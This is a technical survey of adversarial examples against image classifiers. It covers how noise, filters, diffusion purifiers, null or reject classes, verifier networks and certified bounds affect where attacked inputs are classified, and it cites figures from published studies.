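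For models that take both images and text, it is harder to say what counts as the same mistake. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested adversarial images made on a ViT on four such models, including LLaVA and Qwen 2.5-VL. These models answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list. If the surrogate labels a picture "sea lion" and the victim describes "a seal in the water", someone has to decide whether the two match. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with Clarifai and judged the answers by eye. Putting a fixed list of answers in the prompt would make the comparison exact, but it would also force the model to choose a class it might never have mentioned on its own.

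## Where does an adversarial input go when it is disturbed again?

An adversarial image may return to its source class, keep the attacker's label or land in a third class when compression, noise or a defender's filter disturbs it.

*Dithering Defense* (2026) includes pictures that did all of these. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, so fewer levels mean a stronger disturbance. These are the labels for a dog and a cow:

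| Picture | Undithered | 20 levels | 9 levels | 6 levels | 3 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | bottle |
| Attacked dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | bottle |
| Attacked cow | bird | bird | bird | sheep | cow | sheep |

Three levels restored the correct label for both attacked pictures, while two levels sent both to a third class. The attack probably had little to do with the dog's new label, because the clean dog also became a "bottle" at two levels. At six levels, the disturbance moved the attacked cow out of the bird region but was too weak to return it to the cow region, so it was labelled a sheep.

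### Distance and direction

If random noise changes each pixel value by a typical amount σ, the picture moves only about σ along the shortest route to a boundary. About 16% of noisy copies therefore cross a flat boundary at a distance of σ, and 2.3% cross one at 2σ. Even if the picture is right beside the boundary, only half the copies cross, because noise is as likely to push a copy away from the boundary as towards it.

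More noisy copies of the adversarial picture leave the wrong region if that region is thin. Suppose the picture sits in the middle of a tube with a radius of 0.5 that is narrow in 100 perpendicular directions, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 in each direction. The chance of moving at least 0.5 one way along any single direction is about one in 3.5 million. But the combined movement across all 100 directions is about 0.1 × √100 = 1, so nearly every copy leaves the tube. The copies return to the source class if it surrounds the tube, but many land in a third class if other classes surround it.

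*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between wrong regions shaped like thin filaments and those shaped like large balls. Noise easily moves a picture out of a thin filament, but not out of a large ball. A filter instead moves the picture towards ordinary images, which works best when the wrong region is far from the clean picture and can fail when the region comes close to it.

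Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, measured how much noise it takes to move an adversarial image out of the wrong region. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for MNIST and one for ImageNet. They added noise with between 1/32 and 32 times the variance of the attacker's perturbation, drew 100 noisy copies at each level, and sorted the labels into original, adversarial and other. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the attacker's perturbation to move every image out of the wrong region. On ImageNet, the copies of an image usually either all kept their label or all changed it. The "other" group counts the copies that landed in a third class, but Tabacof and Valle published the shares only as a chart.

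### A vote among nearby points

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, based a defence on the labels a network gives to points around an input. They took an MNIST picture of a 0 and used three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack to make a network classify it as each of the other nine digits. They then sampled 10,000 points from a cube around each of the 27 adversarial pictures, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most of the 27 pictures, the network labelled a majority of the points "0". Around the clean picture, it labelled almost all the points "0".

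Their defence samples 1,000 points from a cube around each input and returns the most common label among them. They used the largest cube that didn't reduce accuracy on clean validation pictures, which let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test pictures stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. The share of targeted L2 adversarial examples that kept the attacker's label fell from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

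Cao and Gong attribute this to the examples' closeness to the boundary. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because symmetric noise would carry at most half the points across a single flat boundary. The wrong region must also be thin, or the noise must be lopsided. Both may be true on MNIST, where most pixels are already black and the noise can only make them brighter. The sampled points also lie much farther from the cube's centre than the attack moved the picture. On MNIST, their typical L2 distance from the centre is about 4.8, while the attack's average change was 2.0. This fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that moving an adversarial example out of the wrong class takes noise stronger than the attack.

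The 0.2% figure shows only that the vote removed the attacker's label, not that it restored the correct one. Cao and Gong's other results give a minimum for the number of third-class votes. They made nine targeted versions of each of 100 pictures, one per wrong digit, and also counted the pictures for which at least one version got any wrong label from the vote:

| Attack on MNIST | Versions that kept the target label (of 900) | Pictures with any wrong vote (of 100) | Pictures with a third-class vote |
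|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 2 | 19 | at least 17 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | 1 | 12 | at least 11 |
| Repeated sign steps | 1 | 18 | at least 17 |

In the first row, two versions kept the target label, and they can account for at most two of the 19 pictures. At least 17 pictures therefore had a version that the vote put in a third class. The 19 pictures had 171 versions, so at most 169 of the 900 versions landed in a third class. This means that between 2% and 19% of all versions landed in a third class, at least eight times as many as kept the target label.

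In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) found that the vote restored the correct label after an untargeted attack for 95% of 100 MNIST pictures and 71% of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. But stronger examples, designed with the vote in mind, evaded it. Cao and Gong had also tried pushing examples farther from the clean picture, which helped the attacker until the examples began to leave the target region and enter another class's region.

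### Boundaries in a thousand directions

He and colleagues examined a wider neighbourhood than the cube. On MNIST, they chose 784 random perpendicular directions and searched both ways along each one, making 1,568 searches per picture. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 directions. In each search, they moved the picture outwards in small steps until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label.

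Around ordinary adversarial examples, a small step in nearly every direction led back to the source class. A single flat boundary could not produce this result on MNIST, because a line that approaches the boundary in one direction moves away from it in the other, so at most half of the 1,568 searches could reach it. The source region must therefore wrap around the adversarial picture, as in the tube example.

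He and colleagues also computed the purity of each neighbourhood, the share of directions that lead to its most common neighbouring class, or to its few most common ones. Purity was especially high around ordinary adversarial examples and lower around clean pictures, although the difference was smaller on CIFAR-10. If the source class is the main neighbour, high purity makes an adversarial input unlikely to land in a third class when it is disturbed again.

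He and colleagues give two reasons why the vote failed on the stronger adversarial examples. The boundaries were farther from these examples, and in the MNIST cases they plotted, the source class was less prominent among the neighbours. A noisy copy may stay in the attacker's region, or it may leave and enter the region of another wrong class.

The detector built by He and colleagues is a small neural network that uses the sorted distances and three purity scores to decide whether a picture is clean or adversarial. On MNIST, it separated the stronger examples from clean pictures with 90.4% accuracy, but it needed stronger examples in its training data to do so. Detectors trained only on ordinary adversarial examples missed 40% to 74% of the stronger ones, depending on the dataset and network. He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the boundaries around a clean picture.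 The measurements are also slow, taking about 70 seconds per picture in the slowest experiment, and the detector doesn't supply the correct label.

### How the logits shift under noise

Noise can reveal the source class even if it doesn't restore the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a test that works like this:

1. Record the predicted class y and the logits of the input.
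2. Add random noise many times, and compute how much each other class z gains on y on average.
3. Subtract the average gain for that pair of classes on clean images and divide by the standard deviation, because some pairs are naturally less stable than others.
4. Flag the input if any class's result exceeds a threshold, set so that the test flags only about 1% of clean images.
5. To correct the label, choose the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

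Suppose an adversarial image of a cat has logits of 6 for dog, 3 for cat and 2 for frog, and noise changes them to 5, 4 and 2.2. The gap between dog and cat shrinks by 2, while the gap between dog and frog shrinks by 1.2. The label is still "dog", but the larger shift toward cat suggests that the image was originally classified as a cat.

The main experiments used PGD attacks. On a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, the test flagged 99.1% of attacked images and 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the shifts to improve the corrections. It correctly labelled 92.7% of attacked images and 96.0% of clean ones.

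Adversarial images were, on average, slightly farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones (0.37 compared with 0.27), so closeness to a boundary doesn't explain the effect. Roth and colleagues suggest that adversarial images sit in narrow cones surrounded by the source class, which agrees with the boundaries that He and colleagues measured.

When Roth and colleagues added noise to adversarial images, the source class's probability at first rose faster than any other rival's, but on average it never became the highest. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports better recovery from Carlini and Wagner's attack, where a little noise restored the correct label, though much more made the predictions random. One likely reason is that this attack stops close to the boundary by default, while PGD continues past it. Noise also restored the correct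 label less often after targeted attacks than after untargeted ones.

Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. On a smaller network, the test flagged 91.6% of images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 77.9% got the correct label. At least 13.7% were therefore flagged but still given the attacker's label or another wrong one.

Roth and colleagues also ran the test against an attacker who knew about it and optimised each perturbation over 100 noisy copies. Detection on the WideResNet fell to 71.4% and corrected accuracy to 56.0%. A few months later, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) described an attack designed against the test, which reduced detection to 2.2% or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) relays the general criticism that a test built for certain adversarial examples may not work for all of them.

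### Recovering the label from curvature

Fawzi and colleagues used the shape of the boundary more directly. A boundary that bends away from a clean image bends around an adversarial image just across it, so its average curvature is negative when measured from the clean image and positive when measured from the adversarial one.

Their test draws random directions and estimates the curvature of the boundary with each other class along them. If the average curvature exceeds a threshold, the test flags the image and returns the class whose boundary has the highest curvature. To save time, it computes the curvature at the image itself instead of searching for the nearest boundary point. This approximation is reasonable only if the boundary is very close to the image.

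Fawzi and colleagues tried the test on ImageNet with DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, detection was more than 95% accurate at the best threshold. The test recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. An image that the test misses keeps the attacker's label, while a flagged image can get another wrong label if the wrong boundary has the highest curvature. The recovery rates don't show how often each failure occurred.

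Detection became less accurate when the researchers multiplied the perturbations by 2 or 5. They didn't try an attack designed to evade the test, but this result suggests that simply using a larger perturbation would help an attacker.

Larger perturbations also make the method in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* less reliable. It attacks the adversarial image again to push it back. The method succeeded less often as the attacker's target moved from the classifier's second choice for the clean image to its fifth, because reaching a less likely class took a larger perturbation and left the image farther from the original.

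### Filters and purifiers

How much of a perturbation a filter must remove depends on how far the attack went past the boundary. Roth and colleagues found that the source class and the wrong class tied, on average, 43% of the way along the straight line from a clean image to its PGD version. A filter that only shrank the perturbation would have to remove more than 57% of it to restore a typical image. For DeepFool, which goes only about 2% past the boundary, removing a few per cent could be enough.

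This may be why compression works on some images and fails on others. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) shows a stop sign that a classifier misclassified as a speed limit of 100 until JPEG compression restored the correct label. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression reversed small single-step perturbations but not larger ones.

Stalder and colleagues combined noise with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with each kind of preprocessing and measured how many images the networks classified correctly:

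| Preprocessing | Clean images | Standard L∞ attack | Attack that averages over the randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Combining the preprocessing with adversarial training worked better than either method alone. On an adversarially trained network, the preprocessing raised accuracy under a standard battery of attacks from 58.28% to 67.24%. When the attacks averaged over the randomness, accuracy rose only to 62.36%, about half the gain.

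A more elaborate defense is to purify the input with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic images. The defender adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes a trade-off in how much noise to add, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases what the image shows.

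In the second case, the purifier may produce a clean-looking image of something else. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) calls this purification error and illustrates it with two clusters of data, at 1 and −1 on a line. Suppose the purifier sends each noisy point to the nearer cluster. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3% of points from the cluster at 1 end up at −1. If the standard deviation is 1, about 16% do. With many classes, a point may end up in a cluster that belongs to neither the source class nor the target class.

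Purification can cause errors even on images that were never attacked. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports 94.89% accuracy on clean images without purification, 95.54% with low-noise purification and 80.60% with high-noise purification, a loss of about 14 percentage points caused by the purifier. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) finds that diffusion purifiers are more likely to cause mistakes on images unlike those in the training set, even if the classifier alone gets them right.

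Purifiers also seldom return an attacked image to where it started. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small perturbations and found that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect the perturbations, and less often restore the original response. A redirected image can lose the attacker's label and still be misclassified.

Few studies of purification report how often a purified adversarial image lands in a third class. Nguyen and colleagues' method correctly classified a record 44.23% of ImageNet images under a strong set of attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, at an L∞ limit of 4/255. The other 55.77% got a wrong label, but robust accuracy doesn't show which one. To measure the third-class share, researchers would have to give each attack a target class, then report what share of the same images got the correct label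 and what share got the target label. The rest would be the images that landed in a third class.

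## Does an added reject class catch adversarial inputs?

Filters and purifiers are meant to restore a picture's correct label. A classifier could instead reject the input, but an ordinary one can't, because it always outputs the class with the largest of its K logits. It assigns a label even to random pixels. One of Somepalli and colleagues' networks classified every picture of random pixels as a "bird".

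*Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) shows the problem with three-pixel images, whose input space is a cube. Brightness falls from one pixel to the next in one class and rises in the other. The training images lie in four small boxes that fill at most 0.4% of the cube. After ordinary training, the two classes' regions filled the entire cube, and parts of each lay close to genuine examples of the other class. Roos then replaced half the training images with random noise labelled "null", meaning neither class. The two regions shrank to fit tightly around the real examples, and the null class filled the rest of the cube.

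Systems that can decline to answer predate this work. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could plausibly belong to several classes, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Ambiguity rejection catches an adversarial input just past a boundary, where two classes nearly tie, but misses one deep in the wrong region, where the classifier is confident. A null class is meant to catch the second input too, on the grounds that it doesn't resemble any real picture.

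### Training a NULL label

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added an eleventh label to a digit classifier and a forty-fourth to a classifier of German traffic signs. They didn't want it to reject every slightly unusual picture, so they made the NULL probability depend on the size of the perturbation:

1. Train the network on clean pictures for one pass through the data.
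2. Attack a set of validation pictures by changing one pixel at a time until the network mislabels them, and record how many pixels each one took.
3. Set the NULL probability for a given perturbation size to the share of these pictures that a smaller perturbation had already fooled.
4. Train for another 200 passes, half the time on clean pictures and half the time on attacked ones, with a random number of changed pixels. The attack in this step pushes each picture towards all the valid classes equally.

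The desired output for an attacked picture divides the probability between NULL and the valid classes. If NULL gets p, the source class gets q(1 − p), and the other classes share the remaining (1 − q)(1 − p) equally. Hosseini and colleagues used q = 0.9 for digits. Suppose changing 5% of the pixels fools the network on 60% of the validation pictures. An attacked 7 with 5% of its pixels changed should then get 0.6 for NULL, 0.36 for "7" and about 0.004 for each other digit.

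As the perturbation grows, the desired label changes from the source class to NULL once p exceeds 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. No other class is ever the desired label, so such an attack could not make a network that learned this perfectly predict a wrong class.

Accuracy on clean pictures changed little, going from 99.35% to 99.46% on digits and from 97.77% to 97.37% on traffic signs. Since a clean picture labelled NULL counts as an error, the network rejected at most 0.54% of the clean digits and 2.63% of the clean signs.

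The attackers had no access to the network's weights. They trained a surrogate on 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled signs, and in some tests they could also get the victim network's labels for pictures they chose. Targeted examples from a surrogate had worked against an undefended digit network 66% of the time with a perturbation of 10% of the maximum, and 78% of the time with 20%. None of the attacks worked against the NULL-trained digit network, even though an untargeted attack counted as a success if the network gave any label except the source class and NULL, whether or not the surrogate gave the same label. On traffic signs, attacks that changed a few pixels had a success rate close to zero, and attacks with an L∞ limit succeeded less than 10% of the time. The successes came mostly from medium-sized perturbations, because the network usually gave the correct label after small ones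 and NULL after large ones.

These results are good, but the attack was weak. A surrogate trained on 100 digits is a poor copy of the defended network, and querying that network helped little because it classified most of the attacker's images as NULL. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could compute gradients on the defended network itself.

### Null samples between the digits

Roos trained digit classifiers without adversarial examples. Half of the training pictures were null samples of up to three kinds: uniform noise, the average of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Training used about 600,000 null samples, but there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST pictures, so where the null samples lie among them matters far more than how many there are.

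Roos trained 30 networks for each combination of null samples, plus 30 ordinary ones. The ordinary networks labelled 99.23% of clean test pictures correctly, and the null-trained networks slightly fewer, about 99%. Roos then made 1,000 adversarial pictures for each ordinary network by taking a single step along the sign of the gradient, using the shortest step that worked, and tested the null-trained networks on them.

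With a good mixture of null samples, wrong labels fell to nearly zero. The networks labelled most of the pictures null and gave a small number their correct label again. (Roos gives the exact shares only as bar charts.) The networks also labelled nearly every picture null once the step exceeded 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although people could still read most of the digits easily.

Using only uniform noise as null samples hardly helped. Averages of two digits protected the network up to a step size of about 0.6, above which wrong labels returned, while shuffled digits protected it from about 0.5 upwards. Networks trained on both averaged and shuffled digits made almost no wrong predictions at any step size.

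Roos explains this by the shape of the data. Nearly every pixel in a digit is either black or white, so the pictures sit close to the corners of input space, and an average of two digits lies between two corners. A step of 0.5 takes an attacked picture about halfway to another corner, which is where the null samples are, and a longer step takes it past them.

### A null region on the way is not enough

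The classifier labels only the final input, so an attack that crosses a null region and lands beyond it succeeds. Suppose a clean cat picture lies at 0 on a line through input space. The cat region runs to 1, the null region from 1 to 3, and the dog region starts at 3. An attacker who can move the picture by at most 2.8 along this line can reach only "cat" or "null", but one who can move it by 3.5 can reach the dog region.

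A line also shows only one direction. If the frog region begins 1.5 away in another direction, with no null region in front of it, the attacker with a limit of 2.8 can reach it. If the attacker accepts any wrong label and the search changes direction to find one, a null region that blocks the way to "dog" could even make a third class more likely.

Protection therefore requires *every* point within the permitted distance to belong to the source class or the null class. Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) defines a robust detector this way, and also requires the clean picture to get its correct label. Without that second condition, a system that rejected everything would count as perfectly robust. Laidlaw and Feizi's *Playing it Safe* (2019) applies the first condition in training, using a loss that is low whenever the correct class or the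 "abstain" class has a high probability.

Neither Hosseini and colleagues nor Roos checked the condition. In their tests, the defended network assigned the inputs produced by particular attacks on other networks to either the null class or the source class. An attacker with access to the defended network can search the rest of the permitted set for a point that it assigns to some other class.

### Attackers who can see the reject region

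Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, tested their own defence against such an attacker. The defence rejects inputs whose features lie far from those of every known class. It feeds the features from each of three layers of a trained network to a separate support vector machine, whose class scores fall as an input moves away from the training examples. A fourth support vector machine combines these scores. If no class's final score exceeds a threshold θ, the system rejects the input, which is the same as adding a null class with a constant score of θ.

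Their three-class illustration is a plane with three coloured decision regions and a white reject region. A circle around the starting point marks how far the attacker may move it. The attacker looks for the point in the circle where the source class's score minus the highest wrong class's score is lowest, ignoring the reject score. In white areas all the class scores are low, so this difference is near zero. Well inside a wrong class's region it is strongly negative, so the search moves towards a wrong class and away from the white area.

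In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sotgiu and colleagues set θ so that the system rejected 10% of clean pictures. On both datasets, as the perturbation grew, the system at first rejected more of the attacked pictures, whose features were far from any class. With still larger perturbations, their features became indistinguishable from those of ordinary training pictures, and the defence failed. The defence still did better than an undefended network, and slightly better than an earlier version that used only the last layer.

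Distance in feature space can still be useful. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that a classifier that can abstain may be robust even when one that must always answer is not. Its error bound falls as the input's features get farther from training examples of other classes. But the guarantee depends on the network keeping the classes well apart, and successful attacks on ordinary networks move a picture's features right into another class.

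Detectors had already performed poorly against attackers who knew about them. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to those examples.

### A second network as a check

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) describes a defence that does better, though still far from well. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it as a verifier. The system accepts the classifier's label only if the verifier also gives that label a high enough probability. If the classifier labels a picture "dog" and the verifier labels it "frog", the system rejects the picture. The defence therefore relies on the two models making different mistakes, which also make it harder for an attacker to transfer examples between models.

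An attacker who can see both networks will try to force the same mistake on both. The verifier therefore trains on examples made for that purpose, and learns to give them their original label. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the whole system, using 1,000 targeted examples per test that had already made the classifier give the target label:

| Pictures | Clean pictures rejected | Attacks accepted, L∞ limit of 8/255 | Attacks accepted, L2 limit of 3 |
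|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.1% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Four older kinds of detector accepted 97% to 100% of L∞ attacks designed against them. Nearly all of the improvement comes from training on attacks that target the verifier. Without that training, the verifier accepted 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

Image size may explain why the L2 results look erratic. Shifting every value of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74, so a limit of 3 allows much larger changes than those used to train the verifier. A full-size STL-10 image has nine times as many pixels, so the same shift has an L2 length of 5.2, and a limit of 3 is tighter than the 8/255 limit.

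Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept only examples that the classifier assigned to the target class, so their figures exclude attacks that ended in a third class. It would be useful to know whether the verifier rejects those more often.

Even a 5% rejection rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pictures are attacks like those in the CIFAR-10 test with the L∞ limit. The system would catch about 43 of them and reject about 5,500 clean pictures, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Whether that is tolerable depends on what follows a rejection. Hosseini and colleagues point out that in medicine it may mean only another test. For a car in traffic, handing control to the driver 5% of the time would be a serious fault. An attacker who only wants to stop the car could also aim for the reject class.

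On CIFAR-10, making the classifier itself robust seems to work better. The most robust model in the catalogue that Bunzel tested has no reject option, yet it labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under untargeted attacks with the same L∞ limit. The verifier's main advantage is that a developer can add it without retraining the classifier.

### Is rejecting easier than classifying?

Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial inputs is only somewhat easier than classifying them correctly, even though it seems that noticing something is wrong with a picture should be easier than working out what it originally showed. A detector that is robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, but the classifier is very slow.

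Suppose every point within 2.8 of a clean cat picture is labeled either "cat" or "null", and an attacker moves the picture by at most 1.4. If the detector accepts the result, the label is "cat". If it rejects the result, we can search all the points within 1.4 of the result for one that the detector accepts, and use that point's label. All of these points are within 2.8 of the clean picture, so none has a wrong label. The clean picture is one of them, so the search can always find "cat".

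The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust up to ε if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. However, the detector's accuracy on clean pictures falls to the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

Tramèr used the first result to check whether the claims for 14 published detectors were plausible. For 12 of them, the reported success implied a classifier more robust than any known in 2021. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attacks with an L2 limit of 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30%. The more likely explanation for such a gap is that the detectors were tested with weak attacks. The slow search could also explain it in principle, but there was little sign that a lack of computing power was holding robust classifiers back.

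Passing this test doesn't prove much, however. A later attack defeated one of the two detectors that passed, Roth and colleagues' noise test.

### Certified rejection

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, so it doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. With a reject class a, the proof has to show that for every wrong class k and every point x′ within the limit,

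max(z_y(x′) − z_k(x′), z_a(x′) − z_k(x′)) ≥ 0,

where y is the source class. In words, the source class or the reject class always scores at least as high as k. This is the condition on the whole permitted set again, and because k runs over all the wrong classes, it rules out third classes along with the target.

No computer can check every point, so the usual method works one layer at a time, computing a range that contains every value each neuron could take within the limit. If the proof succeeds, the picture is safe. Because the computed ranges are wider than the true ones, the proof can fail even when no attack works.

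Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, found that several reject classes work better than one. A possible reason is that each class's region in the last layer's feature space is convex, so it takes more than one reject class to surround another class. But with ten reject classes on CIFAR-10, many caught the same attacks, and the network did worse than with one until the researchers added a penalty for leaving classes unused.

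They also attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD, at an L∞ limit of 0.4 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | MNIST: clean error | MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: clean error | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no reject class | 2.91% | 11.35% | 49.78% | 68.48% |
| Certified training, no reject class | 2.27% | 6.68% | 50.51% | 65.23% |
| Certified training, one reject class | 4.74% | 4.15% | 55.60% | 63.63% |
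| Certified training, several reject classes | 4.97% | 3.91% | 56.44% | 60.29% |

Rejecting a clean picture counts as an error here, while rejecting an attacked one counts as a success for the defender. In both datasets, the reject classes lowered the attack's success rate but raised the clean error. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* that, for two classes, this trade-off exists however the designer chooses the reject region. The rise in clean error is large on CIFAR-10, where the network with several reject classes rejects or mislabels more than half of the clean pictures.

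The certified results also agree with Tramèr's factor of two. The best certified detector he considered protected 37% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 8/255, and the best certified classifier protected 39% at 4/255. When he doubled both limits, the figures were 32% and 33%.

Certified classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of the input also abstain when the vote is too close to support a guarantee. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports these abstentions because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee.

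A different approach limits how fast the logits can change. A network has a Lipschitz constant L if its vector of logits never changes by more than L per unit of movement in input space. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show that the label then can't change within an L2 distance equal to the gap between the two highest logits divided by (√2 × L). For a cat photograph with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the gap is 2, so the guaranteed distance is 1.41 if L is 1 and 0.14 if L is 10.

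This leads to a simple reject rule under which the system accepts an input only if its guaranteed distance is at least ε. If an attacker has moved a clean picture by at most ε and the system accepts the result, the clean picture lies within the guaranteed distance of the result and must have the same label. As Brau and colleagues stress, such a certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct, so a picture that the classifier mislabels without any attack may keep its wrong label.

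For ordinary networks nobody knows the exact value of L, and the easily computed upper bounds are so large that the rule would reject nearly every input. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, estimate L near each input by perturbing the input slightly and measuring how much the scores change. The proof covers only the inputs for which the estimate is high enough. On an ordinary VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every successful attack within the limit, and the proof covered between 62% and 82% of the attacks.

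But at an L2 limit of 0.5, one of these detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean pictures, so catching every attack is weak evidence that it can tell attacks from clean pictures. When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the network first, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean pictures and still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, it rejected only 3.6% of clean pictures, but with a smaller limit of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that size spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture alters each value by less than a tenth of one colour step.
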